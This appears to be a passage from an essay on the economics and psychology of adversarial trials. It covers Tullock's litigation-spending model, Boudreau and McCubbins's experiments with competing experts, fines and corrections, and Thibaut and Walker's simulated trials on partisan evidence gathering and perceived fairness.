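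A standard model makes it possible to check this. Suppose the homeowner has the better case and the loser must pay a repair bill of $100,000. She spends x, the builder spends y, and q measures the strength of her case. She wins with probability

qx/(qx + (1 − q)y).

An extra dollar from the homeowner raises this probability by

q(1 − q)y/(qx + (1 − q)y)²,

and an extra dollar from the builder lowers it by

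q(1 − q)x/(qx + (1 − q)y)².

Each side keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. This can be true of both sides only if x and y are equal. The denominator of each fraction is then x², so the condition becomes q(1 − q) × $100,000/x = 1, and each side spends q(1 − q) times the $100,000 stake.

When the case is evenly balanced (q is 0.5), each side spends $25,000. Together they spend half the value of the case, and the homeowner wins half the time. When q is 0.8, each spends $16,000 and she wins 80 per cent of the time. She would have won just as often if each had spent $100, so Tullock was right that the spending cancels out. But the stronger case usually wins, so the outcome isn't the lottery he described.

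The builder fights the second case although he will probably lose it. Giving in would cost him $100,000, while a trial costs him $80,000 on average plus $16,000 in fees, so he saves $4,000. Both sides would do better to settle for any amount between the $64,000 the homeowner expects to gain from a trial and the $96,000 the builder expects to lose. Most civil cases do settle, and a fair estimate of the waste has to allow for that.

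The strength of a case, q, can come from how easily each side finds support for it, as it did for the engineers who drilled test holes in an earlier example. A quarter of the wall was bad, so q was 0.25 for the homeowner, and each side spent 0.25 × 0.75 × $100,000, or $18,750.

Tullock's own formula differs from the one above. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* traces the contest to his publications of 1975 and 1980. The chance of winning depends on spending raised to a power R, according to Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*. With two sides, the homeowner wins with probability xᴿ/(xᴿ + yᴿ). The basic version leaves out the merits of the case, and the two formulas match only when R is 1 and q is 0.5.

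R measures how much outspending the opponent improves a side's odds of winning. If one side spends twice as much as the other, its odds are two to one when R is 1 and four to one when R is 2. For values of R up to 2, each side spends R/4 of the stake in equilibrium, so together they spend half the stake when R is 1 and all of it when R is 2. Tullock's prediction that litigants use up the whole stake therefore requires an R of about 2, which is a strong assumption about how much lawyers' fees affect verdicts. Charles Rowley writes in his introduction to Tullock's *Virginia Political Economy* (2004) that Tullock worked out in his 1980 essay "Efficient Rent Seeking" when competitors would spend less than the prize, exactly as much, or more. In equilibrium the two sides can't spend more than the stake on average, because at least one of them would do better to spend nothing.

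Tullock also thought the arms race was worse under the American rule, where each side pays its own lawyer, than under the English rule, where the loser pays for both. This model implies the opposite. In an evenly balanced case under the English rule, each side expects the other to pay half of any extra dollar, on average, and losing becomes more expensive as the bill grows. However much they already spend, each side gains by spending a little more. English courts restrain this spending partly by limiting the costs a winner can recover.

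### When one side can't afford the contest

The result that the stronger case usually wins assumes that both sides can pay. Suppose q is 0.8 but the homeowner has only $4,000 to spend. The builder then does best to spend $24,000, and the homeowner wins with probability 0.8 × 4/(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24), or 40 per cent, so the better case usually loses. The two sides together spend slightly less than before.

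This supports Frank's worry about poor litigants more than Tullock's worry about waste. One remedy is to limit each side to $4,000, which would bring the homeowner's chance back to 80 per cent and cut the total bill to $8,000. Paying for her lawyer would also restore her chance, but the two sides would again spend $32,000. Frank proposed an official who gathers evidence for both sides, and the results would fall somewhere between these, depending on the official's cost and skill.

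### Whether an official would do it more cheaply

Zywicki accepts that adversarial trials cost more, so he says the only economic defence of them is that they make fewer mistakes. Suppose an official could investigate the wall for $10,000 and be right 75 per cent of the time, while an adversarial trial with q at 0.8 costs $32,000 and is right 80 per cent of the time. The trial costs $22,000 more and prevents one extra mistake in every 20 cases, so it is worth the money only if a mistake does at least $440,000 of damage, more than four times the repair bill. A mistake might do that much damage, since other builders will skimp on steel if they learn that courts often let them off, but this would be hard to show.

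In a 1999 article on the economics of evidence law, Richard Posner made this kind of comparison, weighing the expense and duplication of two private searches against the weaker motives of a salaried official, who gains little by looking harder. Tullock argued that a European judge has a reason not to call unnecessary witnesses because he has to sit through the hearing himself, whereas an American litigant can question the other side's executives for hours without paying for their time. Both points seem right, because a judge who has to do the work of gathering evidence but suffers little from a mistake has a reason to avoid waste and also a reason to stop too early, which adds a motive to the habit Fuller saw in the lone investigator.

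Tullock also gave custom and lawyers' self-interest as reasons why English-speaking countries kept a system he thought so plainly worse. He traced the custom to trial by battle, regarding lawyers as the successors of its champions, and he said many lawyers would have to sell vacuum cleaners if the system changed. These reasons may explain why lawyers would resist reform, but they don't show that the system is inaccurate. Zywicki nevertheless concludes that Tullock's attack on adversarial procedure is stronger, in theory and evidence, than his attack on judge-made law.

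### What better checking would change

If a juror could effortlessly check whether any statement was true, a partisan expert couldn't mislead her, rehearsing a witness would be pointless, and a brutal cross-examination couldn't make a true statement look false. Most of the problems Pound saw with experts and Frank saw with witnesses would no longer affect the verdict. But the courts Pound criticized would be just as slow, and a poor litigant would still need money to find witnesses. Evidence that neither side wanted to mention would stay hidden unless the judge asked for it.

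In the contest, the waste Tullock complained about seems to depend on how much the juror can check. If the juror can check nothing, a false case is as easy to argue as a true one. The side in the right then has a q of 0.5, the parties spend $50,000 between them and the result is a coin toss, just as Tullock said. As the juror becomes able to check more, q rises and spending falls. At a q of 0.95, the parties spend $9,500 between them and the right side wins 95 times in 100. But they save money overall only if the checks are cheap. If each check took a month in a materials laboratory, the parties would spend what they saved on lawyers on tests instead.

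## Do people ignore opposed experts in the laboratory?

Boudreau and McCubbins used maths problems in their 2008 experiment because the answers, unlike a jury's verdict, can be marked right or wrong. The 324 participants, all taking undergraduate classes at a large public university, answered problems from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Participants earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for a blank.

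A control group worked on the problems alone. The other groups first heard from an aligned and an opposed expert, without knowing which was which. The experimenter drew two new experts for each problem and passed on what they chose to say, typically to 11 listeners. Everyone sat behind partitions, and the experimenter either read the statements aloud or handed them out on paper, so listeners couldn't learn anything from an expert's face or voice.

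As the imitation argument implies, Boudreau and McCubbins predicted that these listeners would do no better than the control group, whether the experts only stated an answer ("a" or "b") or argued with each other. They expected listeners to do better only when they could trust what they heard, because lying carried a $15 fine or the experimenter was certain to correct any lie. They made no prediction for smaller fines and less certain checks.

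### Bare statements

Boudreau and McCubbins's tables support a weaker claim than their abstract, which says that competition produces enough truth-telling for jurors to improve their decisions. Subjects who heard two bare statements earned 5.6 cents more per problem than the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also answered significantly more problems correctly, but the accuracy measure counts blanks as wrong answers.

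Suppose a student leaves ten hard problems blank. She earns nothing, and her accuracy is zero. Now suppose that hearing two experts makes her feel she ought to answer, so she tosses a coin for each problem. She gets about five right and five wrong. She still earns nothing, but her accuracy rises to 50 per cent, even though she has learned nothing about maths or the experts.

Blanks do seem to have been common. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, reanalyzed the same experiments, dividing the problems into easy ones, which more than half of the control group answered correctly, and hard ones, which fewer than half did. The control group still made an average profit of about 2 cents on the hard problems. That required more right answers than wrong ones, so they must have left a fair number blank.

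The effects on accuracy and earnings also suggest that part of the gain in accuracy came from guessing. The published coefficients imply that bare statements raised accuracy from about 40 to about 67 per cent. An extra right answer is worth 50 cents if it replaces a blank and a dollar if it replaces a wrong answer, so a rise of 27 percentage points should have increased earnings by at least 13 cents per problem. Earnings rose by less than 6 cents, presumably because wrong answers became more common too. The comparison is rough because the two effects come from different kinds of regression.

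Boudreau and McCubbins then separated out the cases in which both experts had told the truth. In the remaining cases, the experts nearly always contradicted each other, and subjects earned effectively the same as the control group (1.5 cents less). Their accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than the control group's, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. So the theory fit the results fairly well when the experts disagreed. When both experts told the truth, subjects were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than in the other cases, and they earned 25 cents more.

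Researchers have summarized the same basic result in three different ways. Boudreau (2007), in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, described an earlier set of sessions with 144 subjects. Those who heard bare statements earned 19 cents per problem, compared with 13 cents in the control group, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.2). She concluded that competition alone doesn't help people learn. The 2008 abstract says that it does. A year later, Boudreau and McCubbins wrote that competition "tended not to help subjects, in the aggregate", and put the cases of agreement in a footnote. The first and third summaries fit the numbers better.

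However, the effect of hearing bare statements was significantly more favourable on hard problems than on easy ones. Subjects who heard them earned about 13 cents on hard problems, compared with 2 cents for the control group, and 25 cents on easy problems, compared with 29. This would make sense if listeners who already knew the answer had nothing to gain from the experts and were occasionally put off by a contradiction, while those with no idea could benefit when the experts agreed. Boudreau and McCubbins emphasise that people who heard the statements still did worse on hard problems than on easy ones, but the gap was 12 cents, compared with 27 in the control group.

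### Trusting experts who agree

The improvement when both experts told the truth suggests that listeners followed a simple rule of believing the experts whenever they said the same thing. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that people brought this habit from everyday life, where it is sensible. If the builder's engineer and the homeowner's engineer both say that the rain was exceptional, most jurors would accept it without looking at the weather records.

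In the laboratory, two matching statements always mean that one expert has spoken against his own interest. If both say "a", either the answer is a and the opposed expert has given up a chance to mislead, or the answer is b and the aligned expert has misled people he was paid to help. The rule therefore relies on opposed experts telling the truth more often than aligned experts lie.

Boudreau and McCubbins say that the bet usually succeeded, because both experts lied only twice in the sessions with bare statements. But they don't report how often both told the truth, so we can't calculate how reliable the rule was. Their sample of experts was probably small. In the earlier sessions, Boudreau had 12 pairs of experts making bare statements. The opposed expert told the truth in three of the 12 trials, and the aligned expert lied in two. If these were all different trials, the experts agreed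 five times and were right three times. With so few pairs, the rule might have been excellent or only slightly better than a coin toss.

The 37-point gain also covers only the cases in which trusting agreement was correct. Anyone who followed the rule when both experts had lied would have chosen the wrong answer, and there were too few such cases to analyse. A fair estimate of the rule's value would subtract those losses. It would also account for opposed experts choosing when to be honest, since they may have been more willing to tell the truth when they thought most people knew the answer anyway. The regression adjusts for the difficulty of each problem, but probably not perfectly.

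It is less clear why any opposed expert told the truth. Suppose 11 listeners have no idea of the answer and believe the experts when their statements match. If both experts are honest, all 11 answer correctly and the opposed expert loses $5.50. If he lies and the aligned expert is honest, the listeners hear a contradiction and about half of them guess right, so he roughly breaks even. Perhaps some opposed experts disliked lying, even to anonymous strangers behind a partition. Others may have thought that nobody was listening, so it didn't matter what they said.

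If every opposed expert lied and every aligned expert told the truth, the two would never agree, so the rule would never apply and listeners would be only as accurate as they were without advice. If aligned experts also made occasional mistakes, such as misreading the answer or ticking the wrong box, the two would agree only on those mistakes, and the rule would be wrong every time somebody used it. An opposed expert who noticed that people trusted agreement would therefore have good reason to lie every time.

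### Fines and corrections

The results were much clearer when lying had consequences. In some sessions, both experts paid a fine of $15, $5 or $1 for each lie. In others, the experimenter checked their statements and silently replaced any false one with the truth before the listeners heard it. She did this either every time or only when a die landed on 1, 2 or 3, and in some sessions an expert whose lie she replaced also paid $1 or $2. The table compares the experts' honesty with that in the sessions with bare statements, and the listeners' accuracy and earnings with those of the control group. It also includes the sessions with reasons, discussed below. An asterisk marks a difference that isn't statistically significant.

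| Condition | Experts telling the truth | Listeners' accuracy | Earnings per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | – | about +27 points | +5.6¢* |
| $15 fine | +44 points | +56 points | +29.0¢ |
| $5 fine | +45 points | +50 points | +24.9¢ |
| $1 fine | +41 points | +51 points | +23.0¢ |
| Every lie corrected | +22 points* | +54 points | +24.3¢ |
| Every lie corrected, $1 fine | +46 points | +58 points | +30.0¢ |
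| Every lie corrected, $2 fine | all truthful | +60 points | +34.4¢ |
| 50% chance of correction | +5 points* | +23 points | +0.7¢* |
| 50% chance, $1 fine if corrected | +41 points | +46 points | +19.0¢ |
| 50% chance, $2 fine if corrected | +35 points | +40 points | +12.8¢ |
| Reasons, free | −11 points* | +44 points | +12.9¢ |
| Reasons, $1 a turn | −5 points* | +43 points | +15.1¢ |

The fines raised earnings by about as much as the gains in accuracy would predict, so guesswork can't explain the gains. Surprisingly, a $1 fine made experts about as honest as a $15 one. Only the $15 fine is more than an opposed expert could ever gain by lying. Under the $1 fine, an opposed expert facing 11 uninformed listeners who trust agreement loses $5.50 by being honest and only about $1, the fine itself, by lying, so honesty still costs him about $4.50 more.

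Boudreau and McCubbins point out that a lie is hardly worth a $1 fine when the problem is easy, because it would fool almost nobody. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experts must usually have been honest on hard problems too. With a $1 fine, listeners earned about 36 cents on hard problems, which required them to get at least 86 per cent of the problems they answered right. Perhaps the size of the fine mattered less than the fact that lying was treated as an offence. If so, a fine might not work on a professional witness who has heard the oath many times and has a large fee at stake.

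The fine also applied to every lie, whereas in a real trial most lies go unpunished because nobody can prove them. The sessions in which the experimenter checked half the time and fined only the lies she corrected are closer to a real trial. With the $1 fine, a lie in those sessions cost 50 cents on average, and experts were still 41 points more likely to tell the truth than with bare statements. But even then the experimenter knew the right answer. A cross-examining lawyer usually doesn't, and the jury has already heard any lie he exposes.

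When the experimenter corrected every lie but imposed no fine, an expert had no reason to lie and no particular reason to be honest, since the listeners heard the truth either way. Experts weren't significantly more truthful, but the listeners did far better. The listeners still got some problems wrong, although they had passed a quiz on the rules. In informal conversations afterwards, some said they had been bored, had made a mistake or had wanted to see what would happen. Such behaviour is common in laboratories. When Lupia and McCubbins paid subjects to predict that an unseen coin had landed heads, regardless of how it had actually landed, only 86 per cent predicted heads.

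Some of the other results are harder to believe. With a 50 per cent chance of correction and no fine, listeners earned the full 50 cents on easy problems but lost about 9 cents on hard ones. With the same chance of correction, a $2 fine did slightly worse than a $1 fine. These results probably reflect a few rolls of the die and the choices of a few experts. When 11 people hear the same lie, their 11 wrong answers are not independent pieces of evidence. The regressions account for each person answering several problems, but they don't seem to account for a roomful of people hearing the same pair of experts. If so, the published significance levels overstate how certain the results are. The large effects of the fines would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the smaller differences might not.

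Boudreau and McCubbins also report the surprising result that listeners gained nothing from hearing two true statements when the fine was only $5 or $1. They suggest that small fines may have changed what people assumed about the experts. They seem to have misread their own regression. The figure they rely on for the $5 fine, −1.9 cents, is the difference between the benefit of hearing two true statements with that fine and the benefit in the sessions with bare statements. The benefit with bare statements was 25.1 cents, so it was about 23 cents with a $5 fine and, by the same arithmetic, about 19 cents with a $1 fine. These results give no sign that small fines made people suspicious of experts who agreed.

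The 2008 experiment had no sessions with one expert, so it can't show whether the second expert mattered. Boudreau's other sessions, in which a single speaker advised the subjects, allow a loose comparison. When that speaker faced a $15 fine, subjects earned 39 cents per problem, nearly as much as the 43 cents they earned with two experts and the same fine. When the fine was $1, they earned only 17 cents, 4 cents more than the control group's 13. A $1 fine on two experts raised earnings by 23 cents. The subjects and problems differed, so this is only a hint, but a second expert may be most useful when the penalty is too small to make a lone speaker trustworthy.

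### Letting the experts argue

In the remaining sessions, each expert had up to three turns to give reasons, either in his own words or from the researchers' menu. In some of these sessions, each turn cost him $1. He could also say nothing, but he couldn't change his answer.

Every aligned expert told the truth and every opposed expert lied, so the experts never agreed and the rule of trusting agreement was useless. Yet accuracy was 44 points higher than in the control group when reasons were free and 43 points higher when they cost $1. Part of this gain again came from guessing, since a 44-point gain should have added at least 22 cents per problem and earnings rose by only 13. Guessing doesn't raise earnings on average, however, so something else must have caused the 13-cent rise.

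They may have come from reasons that listeners could check for themselves, which is the one exception the theory allows. Suppose the problem says that a shop cuts a price by 20 per cent and then raises it by 20 per cent, and asks whether the final price is (a) the same as the original or (b) lower. The opposed expert writes that the two changes cancel out. The aligned expert writes, "Try $100. It drops to $80, and 20 per cent of 80 is only 16, so you end up at $96." A student who was about to choose (a) can follow this in a few seconds without knowing who wrote it.

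If the reasons helped in this way, they should have helped most on problems where a student could follow the working, and perhaps helped students with better maths scores more. We can look at both in the 2009 paper, which calls subjects sophisticated if their SAT maths score was above the sample median. The table gives their estimated earnings per problem.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Less skilled subjects | More skilled subjects |
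|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 29¢ | 2¢ | 9¢ | 16¢ |
| Bare statements | 25¢ | 13¢ | 7¢ | 19¢ |
| Reasons, free | 45¢ | 12¢ | 27¢ | 34¢ |
| Reasons, $1 a turn | 41¢ | 12¢ | 24¢ | 35¢ |

Compared with bare statements, free reasons added 20 cents to listeners' earnings on easy problems and nothing on hard ones, as one would expect if people were checking the reasoning. Listeners earned close to the maximum of 50 cents on easy problems. On hard ones they earned 12 cents, the same as a person who answers every problem and gets 62 per cent of them right. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that on hard problems either the reasons were too difficult to follow or the experts called each other liars instead of giving reasons.

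The pattern is much weaker, however, when the comparison is with no advice. Free reasons added 16 cents to earnings on easy problems and 10 cents on hard ones, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. People earned significantly more on easy problems than on hard ones whether they read the reasons or had no advice. Boudreau and McCubbins cite the result for those who read the reasons as a perfect match with their predictions about difficulty, but the better test is whether reasons widened the gap between easy and hard problems. They widened it only slightly, from 27 cents to 33, though a ceiling on earnings from easy problems may have hidden a larger effect.

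With free reasons, the more and less skilled groups both gained 18 cents over the control group, so this result doesn't show that better mathematicians got more out of the reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reasons closed the gap between the groups and that the less skilled improved more, but their own figures don't support this. The gap was 7 cents both in the control group and with free reasons. The estimate with free reasons was less precise, so it no longer differed significantly from zero. When reasons cost $1 a turn, the gap was 11 cents, and the more skilled group gained more than the less skilled.

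People may still have checked the reasons. Anyone in this sample could probably follow the arithmetic about the shop, including the less skilled group, whose scores ran from the 27th percentile to the 87th. Reasons for right answers did persuade people more often than reasons for wrong ones. This would not have happened if the opposed experts had imitated honest ones perfectly. It is less clear how listeners told them apart. They may have checked each step, or a correct reason may have reminded them of a method they had learned at school. Some may just have noticed that one expert sounded more sure of himself.

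Showing the control group the same reasons, without the experts, would have helped to separate these possibilities. If that group had improved as much as the other subjects, the contest between the experts would have helped no more than a good hint. This is a serious concern because the experts chose from a menu of explanations written by the researchers, so an aligned expert could pick a correct explanation that he couldn't have come up with himself. The researchers also wrote the false explanations, so the experiment partly tested how well the researchers could argue for a wrong answer. A skilled opponent with an hour to prepare might do much better.

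On hard problems, fines helped people far more than reasons did. A $15 fine raised earnings from 2 cents to 40 and a $1 fine raised them to 36, while free reasons raised them only to 12. Reasons helped least on these problems, where people most needed help, because listeners who depend on the experts' arguments have to understand the problem, while those who can trust the experts don't.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

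Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment exactly. The closest later studies are less encouraging about competition itself. *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022) compared communication with and without competing senders, using a model in which people feel bad when they lie or deceive. These feelings left people better off overall, but competition did not. Competing senders lied a great deal, and receivers failed to allow for it. The senders were the rival sellers mentioned earlier, so the result doesn't directly contradict the maths experiment.

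In another respect, the maths experiment fits a wider pattern. Minozzi and Woon (2024), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, note that people in cheap-talk experiments regularly convey more information than equilibrium predicts, and say this may be partly because most experiments allow only a narrow range of messages. In the sessions with bare statements, experts could say only "a" or "b", so those who disliked lying could not be vague and had to help the listeners. In the sessions with reasons, experts could have stayed silent, yet every opposed expert lied. That makes it harder to believe that a dislike of lying explains all the honesty in the sessions with bare statements, although there may have been too few experts to tell.

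Experience might also reduce that honesty. In the maths experiment, the experimenter chose the pair of experts again for each problem. One person could serve as an expert on as many as 14 problems, but nobody could build a reputation, because the listeners never knew who was speaking. Boudreau and McCubbins wanted this, since most jurors meet a witness only once. But the witness may have testified in 50 trials and had time to learn what persuades jurors. Minozzi and Woon's 2016 experiment also suggests that experience reduces honesty, because exaggeration grew over time, and standard models of how players learn about each other explained only part of the growth.

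The listeners were also unusually well placed to use the advice. Half of them had maths scores at roughly the 90th percentile or above, and they had all studied the kind of problem they were given. They had money at stake and nothing else to do. In a related experiment by McCubbins and Rodriguez, 97 per cent of subjects chose to receive information from others when it was free, but only half did so at a small price and 4 per cent at a larger one. Jurors have to sit through the testimony, though nobody can make them concentrate, and voters can stop listening whenever they like.

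Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reformers should strengthen the penalties and cross-examination that courts already have and needn't switch to an inquisitorial system. The results on fines and corrections support the first half of that advice, but not the second, because no group in the experiment heard from a single neutral expert. Such an expert, with no reason to lie, would presumably have told everyone the right answer, and a listener who believed him would have earned 50 cents every time. Researchers have to compare the two procedures directly to learn whether two partisan experts can match a neutral one who can make mistakes or who makes up his mind too early.

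## Do simulated trials favour two-sided procedure?

In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedure in simulated trials. In their experiments on evidence, presenters could leave out facts but couldn't invent them, so the results bear more on checkable evidence than on claims that cannot be checked.

### One presenter or two

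In an experiment published in 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested Fuller's claim that opposing lawyers keep a judge from making up her mind too early. Diamond and Zeisel (1977) describe the experiment in *Book Review*, which discusses *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker's collection of their studies. The experimenters biased half of the subjects by reading them a series of cases in which the kind of act in question had usually been unlawful. Every subject then heard 50 short facts about a new case, 25 suggesting that the act was lawful and 25 that it wasn't. Half of the subjects heard all the facts from one person, while the others heard one set from a defence presenter and the other from a prosecution presenter.

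Subjects who had heard the earlier cases gave more guilty verdicts, but the effect was smaller with two presenters. Since everyone heard the same 50 facts, the difference must have come from who presented them. The result only partly supports Fuller. He worried about an official who settles on a theory and stops looking, like the one who never checks the weather records. Nobody in the experiment had to look for evidence, and the "inquisitorial" judge was as passive as the adversarial one.

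A less biased judge isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Suppose the act was unlawful in eight of ten earlier cases and the new case comes from the same pool. Evenly balanced evidence doesn't change those odds, so a judge who said "unlawful" would be right 80 per cent of the time. If she ignored the earlier cases and tossed a coin, she would be right only half the time. Courts have good reasons to decide each case on its own evidence, even when doing so doesn't make their decisions more accurate.

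It is also unclear why a second presenter helped. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what adversaries say because they expect them to be biased, but accept a single presenter's facts less critically. But a judge who discounts both sides equally has more reason to rely on what she already believed, so this explanation seems to predict the opposite result. Perhaps the facts were easier to remember when a prosecutor and a defender each presented half of them as a case that needed an answer.

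### How hard partisan lawyers search

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied the lawyers rather than the judge. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a criminal case. A man named Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him to the floor of a tavern and threw something at him. The only question was whether the stabbing was justified self-defence.

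Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case, using points they believed were worth money. Each fact cost more than the one before. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half of them were partisans, who expected to earn more if their side won. The experimenters told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and said their pay didn't depend on the verdict. They also varied whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought favoured his side.

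When only a quarter of the facts favoured their side, the partisans bought 26 facts on average, while neutral students bought about 20. The two groups didn't differ significantly when the evidence was balanced or favoured the partisans. These results only partly support the argument, common among defenders of adversarial trials, that partisans investigate more thoroughly.

Competition didn't produce much more searching in total, either; the main difference was that the side with the weaker case did more of it. With a partisan on each side of a lopsided case, the student with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average and the student with the strong case bought 17, for a total of 44.5. Two neutral students bought 42.5 between them.

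This extra work distorted the evidence the judge heard, because partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side. The weak side found 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, about 7, helped it. The strong side found 17, of which three quarters, about 13, helped it. If each side presented only its helpful facts, the weak side would supply about 35 per cent of what the judge heard, although only 25 per cent of the discovered facts supported it. The actual figure was about 36 per cent.

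Lind and colleagues paired the students to compare three kinds of system. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of facts favouring side A.

| Facts discovered (A–B) | Both lawyers neutral | Only A's lawyer partisan | Both lawyers partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

A lone partisan shifted the balance by roughly ten points whatever the facts were. Two partisans cancelled each other out only when the evidence was balanced, and otherwise made the case look closer than it was. In the earlier example of the engineers' test holes, one-sided evidence still gave the juror the right answer because both engineers drilled equally often. In the simulated trials, the side with the weak case searched about 60 per cent more than its opponent, so a judge who took the evidence at face value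 would have been misled.

Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in this. Suppose the full record is split 50–50, but the first facts to turn up happen to be split 25–75. The partisans' 36–64 is then closer to the full record than a neutral report would be. They concede that if the full record is also 25–75, the judge won't see how strong the better case is. The partisans shift the split by the same amount in both situations, so the shift improves accuracy only if lopsided evidence is usually misleading. A judge who knew about the shift could work back from 36–64 to 25–75, but she would then lose the benefit when the first facts were unrepresentative.

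Adversarial pairs presented no more distinct facts than other pairs did, and every kind of pair averaged between 18 and 20. Competition may also not lead the weaker side to investigate more in practice. As Diamond and Zeisel point out, each student had only one case. A busy lawyer might respond to bad early evidence by settling that case and working on one he could win, so the weaker side would get less investigation.

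Partisans did disclose slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues think these partisans had convinced themselves that the facts were helpful, and students who passed on more unfavourable facts did tend to overestimate the strength of their case. Diamond and Zeisel suggest a more strategic motive. A damaging fact may do less harm if partisans admit it before the other side reveals it, which is why defence lawyers ask their own client about his criminal record. If so, competition brings out some evidence even before the opponent speaks.

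Nobody in this experiment reached a verdict, so it shows how partisanship changes the evidence but not how often judges would have been wrong.

### Witnesses who take on a side

Unlike the facts the students bought, a witness's memory may change depending on who presents it. In "Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence" (1980), Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar had witnesses to an event talk to a lawyer before giving evidence. When the lawyer represented one side, the witness's later account shifted towards that side. This is close to Frank's complaint about rehearsed witnesses, though a witness's account can shift without anyone telling her to lie.

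The damage depends on how many witnesses there are. If ten people watched the wall go up and each side interviews five, the shifts may roughly cancel out. If only one neighbour watched, the side that interviews her gets an advantage that the other can't easily undo. A juror who knows which side interviewed the neighbour can allow for some bias, but doesn't know how much to allow for.

Lawyers may be affected too. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that people who play an adversarial role come to interpret, believe and judge things about a case in favour of their own side. If so, an advocate can sincerely believe a weak case, and a juror's skill at spotting liars won't help against him.

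### What people think is fair

Thibaut and Walker also asked people which procedure they thought was fair. In one study, subjects took part in a mock trial for business espionage, some believing they were guilty, some believing they were innocent and some not knowing. Both they and the observers preferred the adversarial version. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred adversarial procedure when they could choose among several, even though French and German courts don't use it.

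Another study separated three features of adversarial procedure: having two lawyers instead of one, having a lawyer on the client's side, and letting the client choose that lawyer. Each feature increased participants' satisfaction by about the same amount. For observers, only having two lawyers mattered.

None of this measures accuracy. A defendant may reasonably want his own lawyer to have some control over the hearing, or because he is guilty and hopes to be acquitted. Thibaut and Walker found that people preferred adversarial procedure even before they knew which side they would be on, which makes self-interest a less likely explanation, but they could still have been wrong about which procedure finds the truth. Diamond and Zeisel add that college students may be less willing than other adults to hand control to an official.

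The students who played lawyers had a less favourable view of partisanship. Partisans rated their own conduct as less fair than neutral students rated theirs. Neutral students also thought a partisan opponent was less fair than a neutral one, except when the evidence supported the partisan's side.

Diamond and Zeisel's main objection, which applies to the work on both accuracy and fairness, is that Thibaut and Walker compared extreme versions of adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Lawyers in real European courts do more than the extreme inquisitorial version allows, as Langbein describes in Germany, and a strong American judge sometimes takes over the questioning. If the adversarial extreme does better than the inquisitorial one, that doesn't show it would do better than a mixture of the two.

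### Who knows about the damaging fact?

In "An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes" (2000), Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek had two parties dispute a sum of money. One, called Mr. Right, deserved to win, and the other was called Mr. Wrong. The adversarial version left the facts entirely to the parties. In the inquisitorial version, the judge controlled the inquiry and the parties were merely witnesses with a stake in the result.

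The experimenters also varied who knew what. When only Mr. Wrong had the information that would discredit him and Mr. Right had no idea what it was, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered the truth more often and produced more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures when Mr. Wrong had the same kind of information but Mr. Right had a clue about its content.

To see why a clue might matter so much, suppose the builder's files contain a failed load test. If the homeowner's engineer has never heard of any test, he doesn't know what to ask, and the builder's engineer won't mention it. A judge who asks about everything is more likely to find it. But if the homeowner's engineer once saw a testing crew on the site, he can ask about that day in an adversarial hearing until he gets an answer. An inquisitorial hearing only lets him suggest the question to the judge,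 who knows the engineer is biased and may not follow it up.

Adversarial procedure therefore seems to depend on rules that give each side some idea of what the other is hiding, as Frank's proposal for more disclosure before trial would. Most theoretical results about two opposed experts assume that both know everything relevant, so they overstate how useful the second side is when only the party in the wrong knows the damaging fact.

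Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the cases where the decisive fact never came out. Shin's theory implies that an adversarial judge should do well even then, because a party's failure to prove something is informative. They found that their judges didn't reason this way. In the version they published in 2004, inquisitorial judges were more accurate than adversarial ones when the fact stayed hidden.

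Adversarial judges were also more inclined to split the money equally. That may feel fair, but it can waste information. In the earlier example of the burden of proof, a builder in the right could prove it 80 per cent of the time, and a homeowner in the right only 20 per cent. If neither proves anything, the probability that the steel was short is

0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80 per cent.

Suppose the homeowner should get $100,000 if the steel was short and nothing otherwise. A judge who always awards half is wrong by $50,000 every time. A judge who always awards the full sum is wrong by $100,000 in a fifth of these cases, so the average error is $20,000.

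### When a second expert makes jurors doubt both

Judges in these experiments mostly weighed facts about an event, but jurors often have to assess a scientific study. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the United States Supreme Court told trial judges to keep unreliable science out of court. If some got in anyway, the Court expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect the jury.

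The psychologist Margaret Kovera has tested those assumptions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes how she and a colleague asked judges about a study that one side wanted to use in a sexual harassment case. The judges were as likely to admit a badly designed version of the study as a good one. Among lawyers, 95 per cent said they would try to exclude the study whatever its quality, and their planned questions rarely concerned flaws in its design. Mock jurors also overlooked missing control groups and other serious problems.

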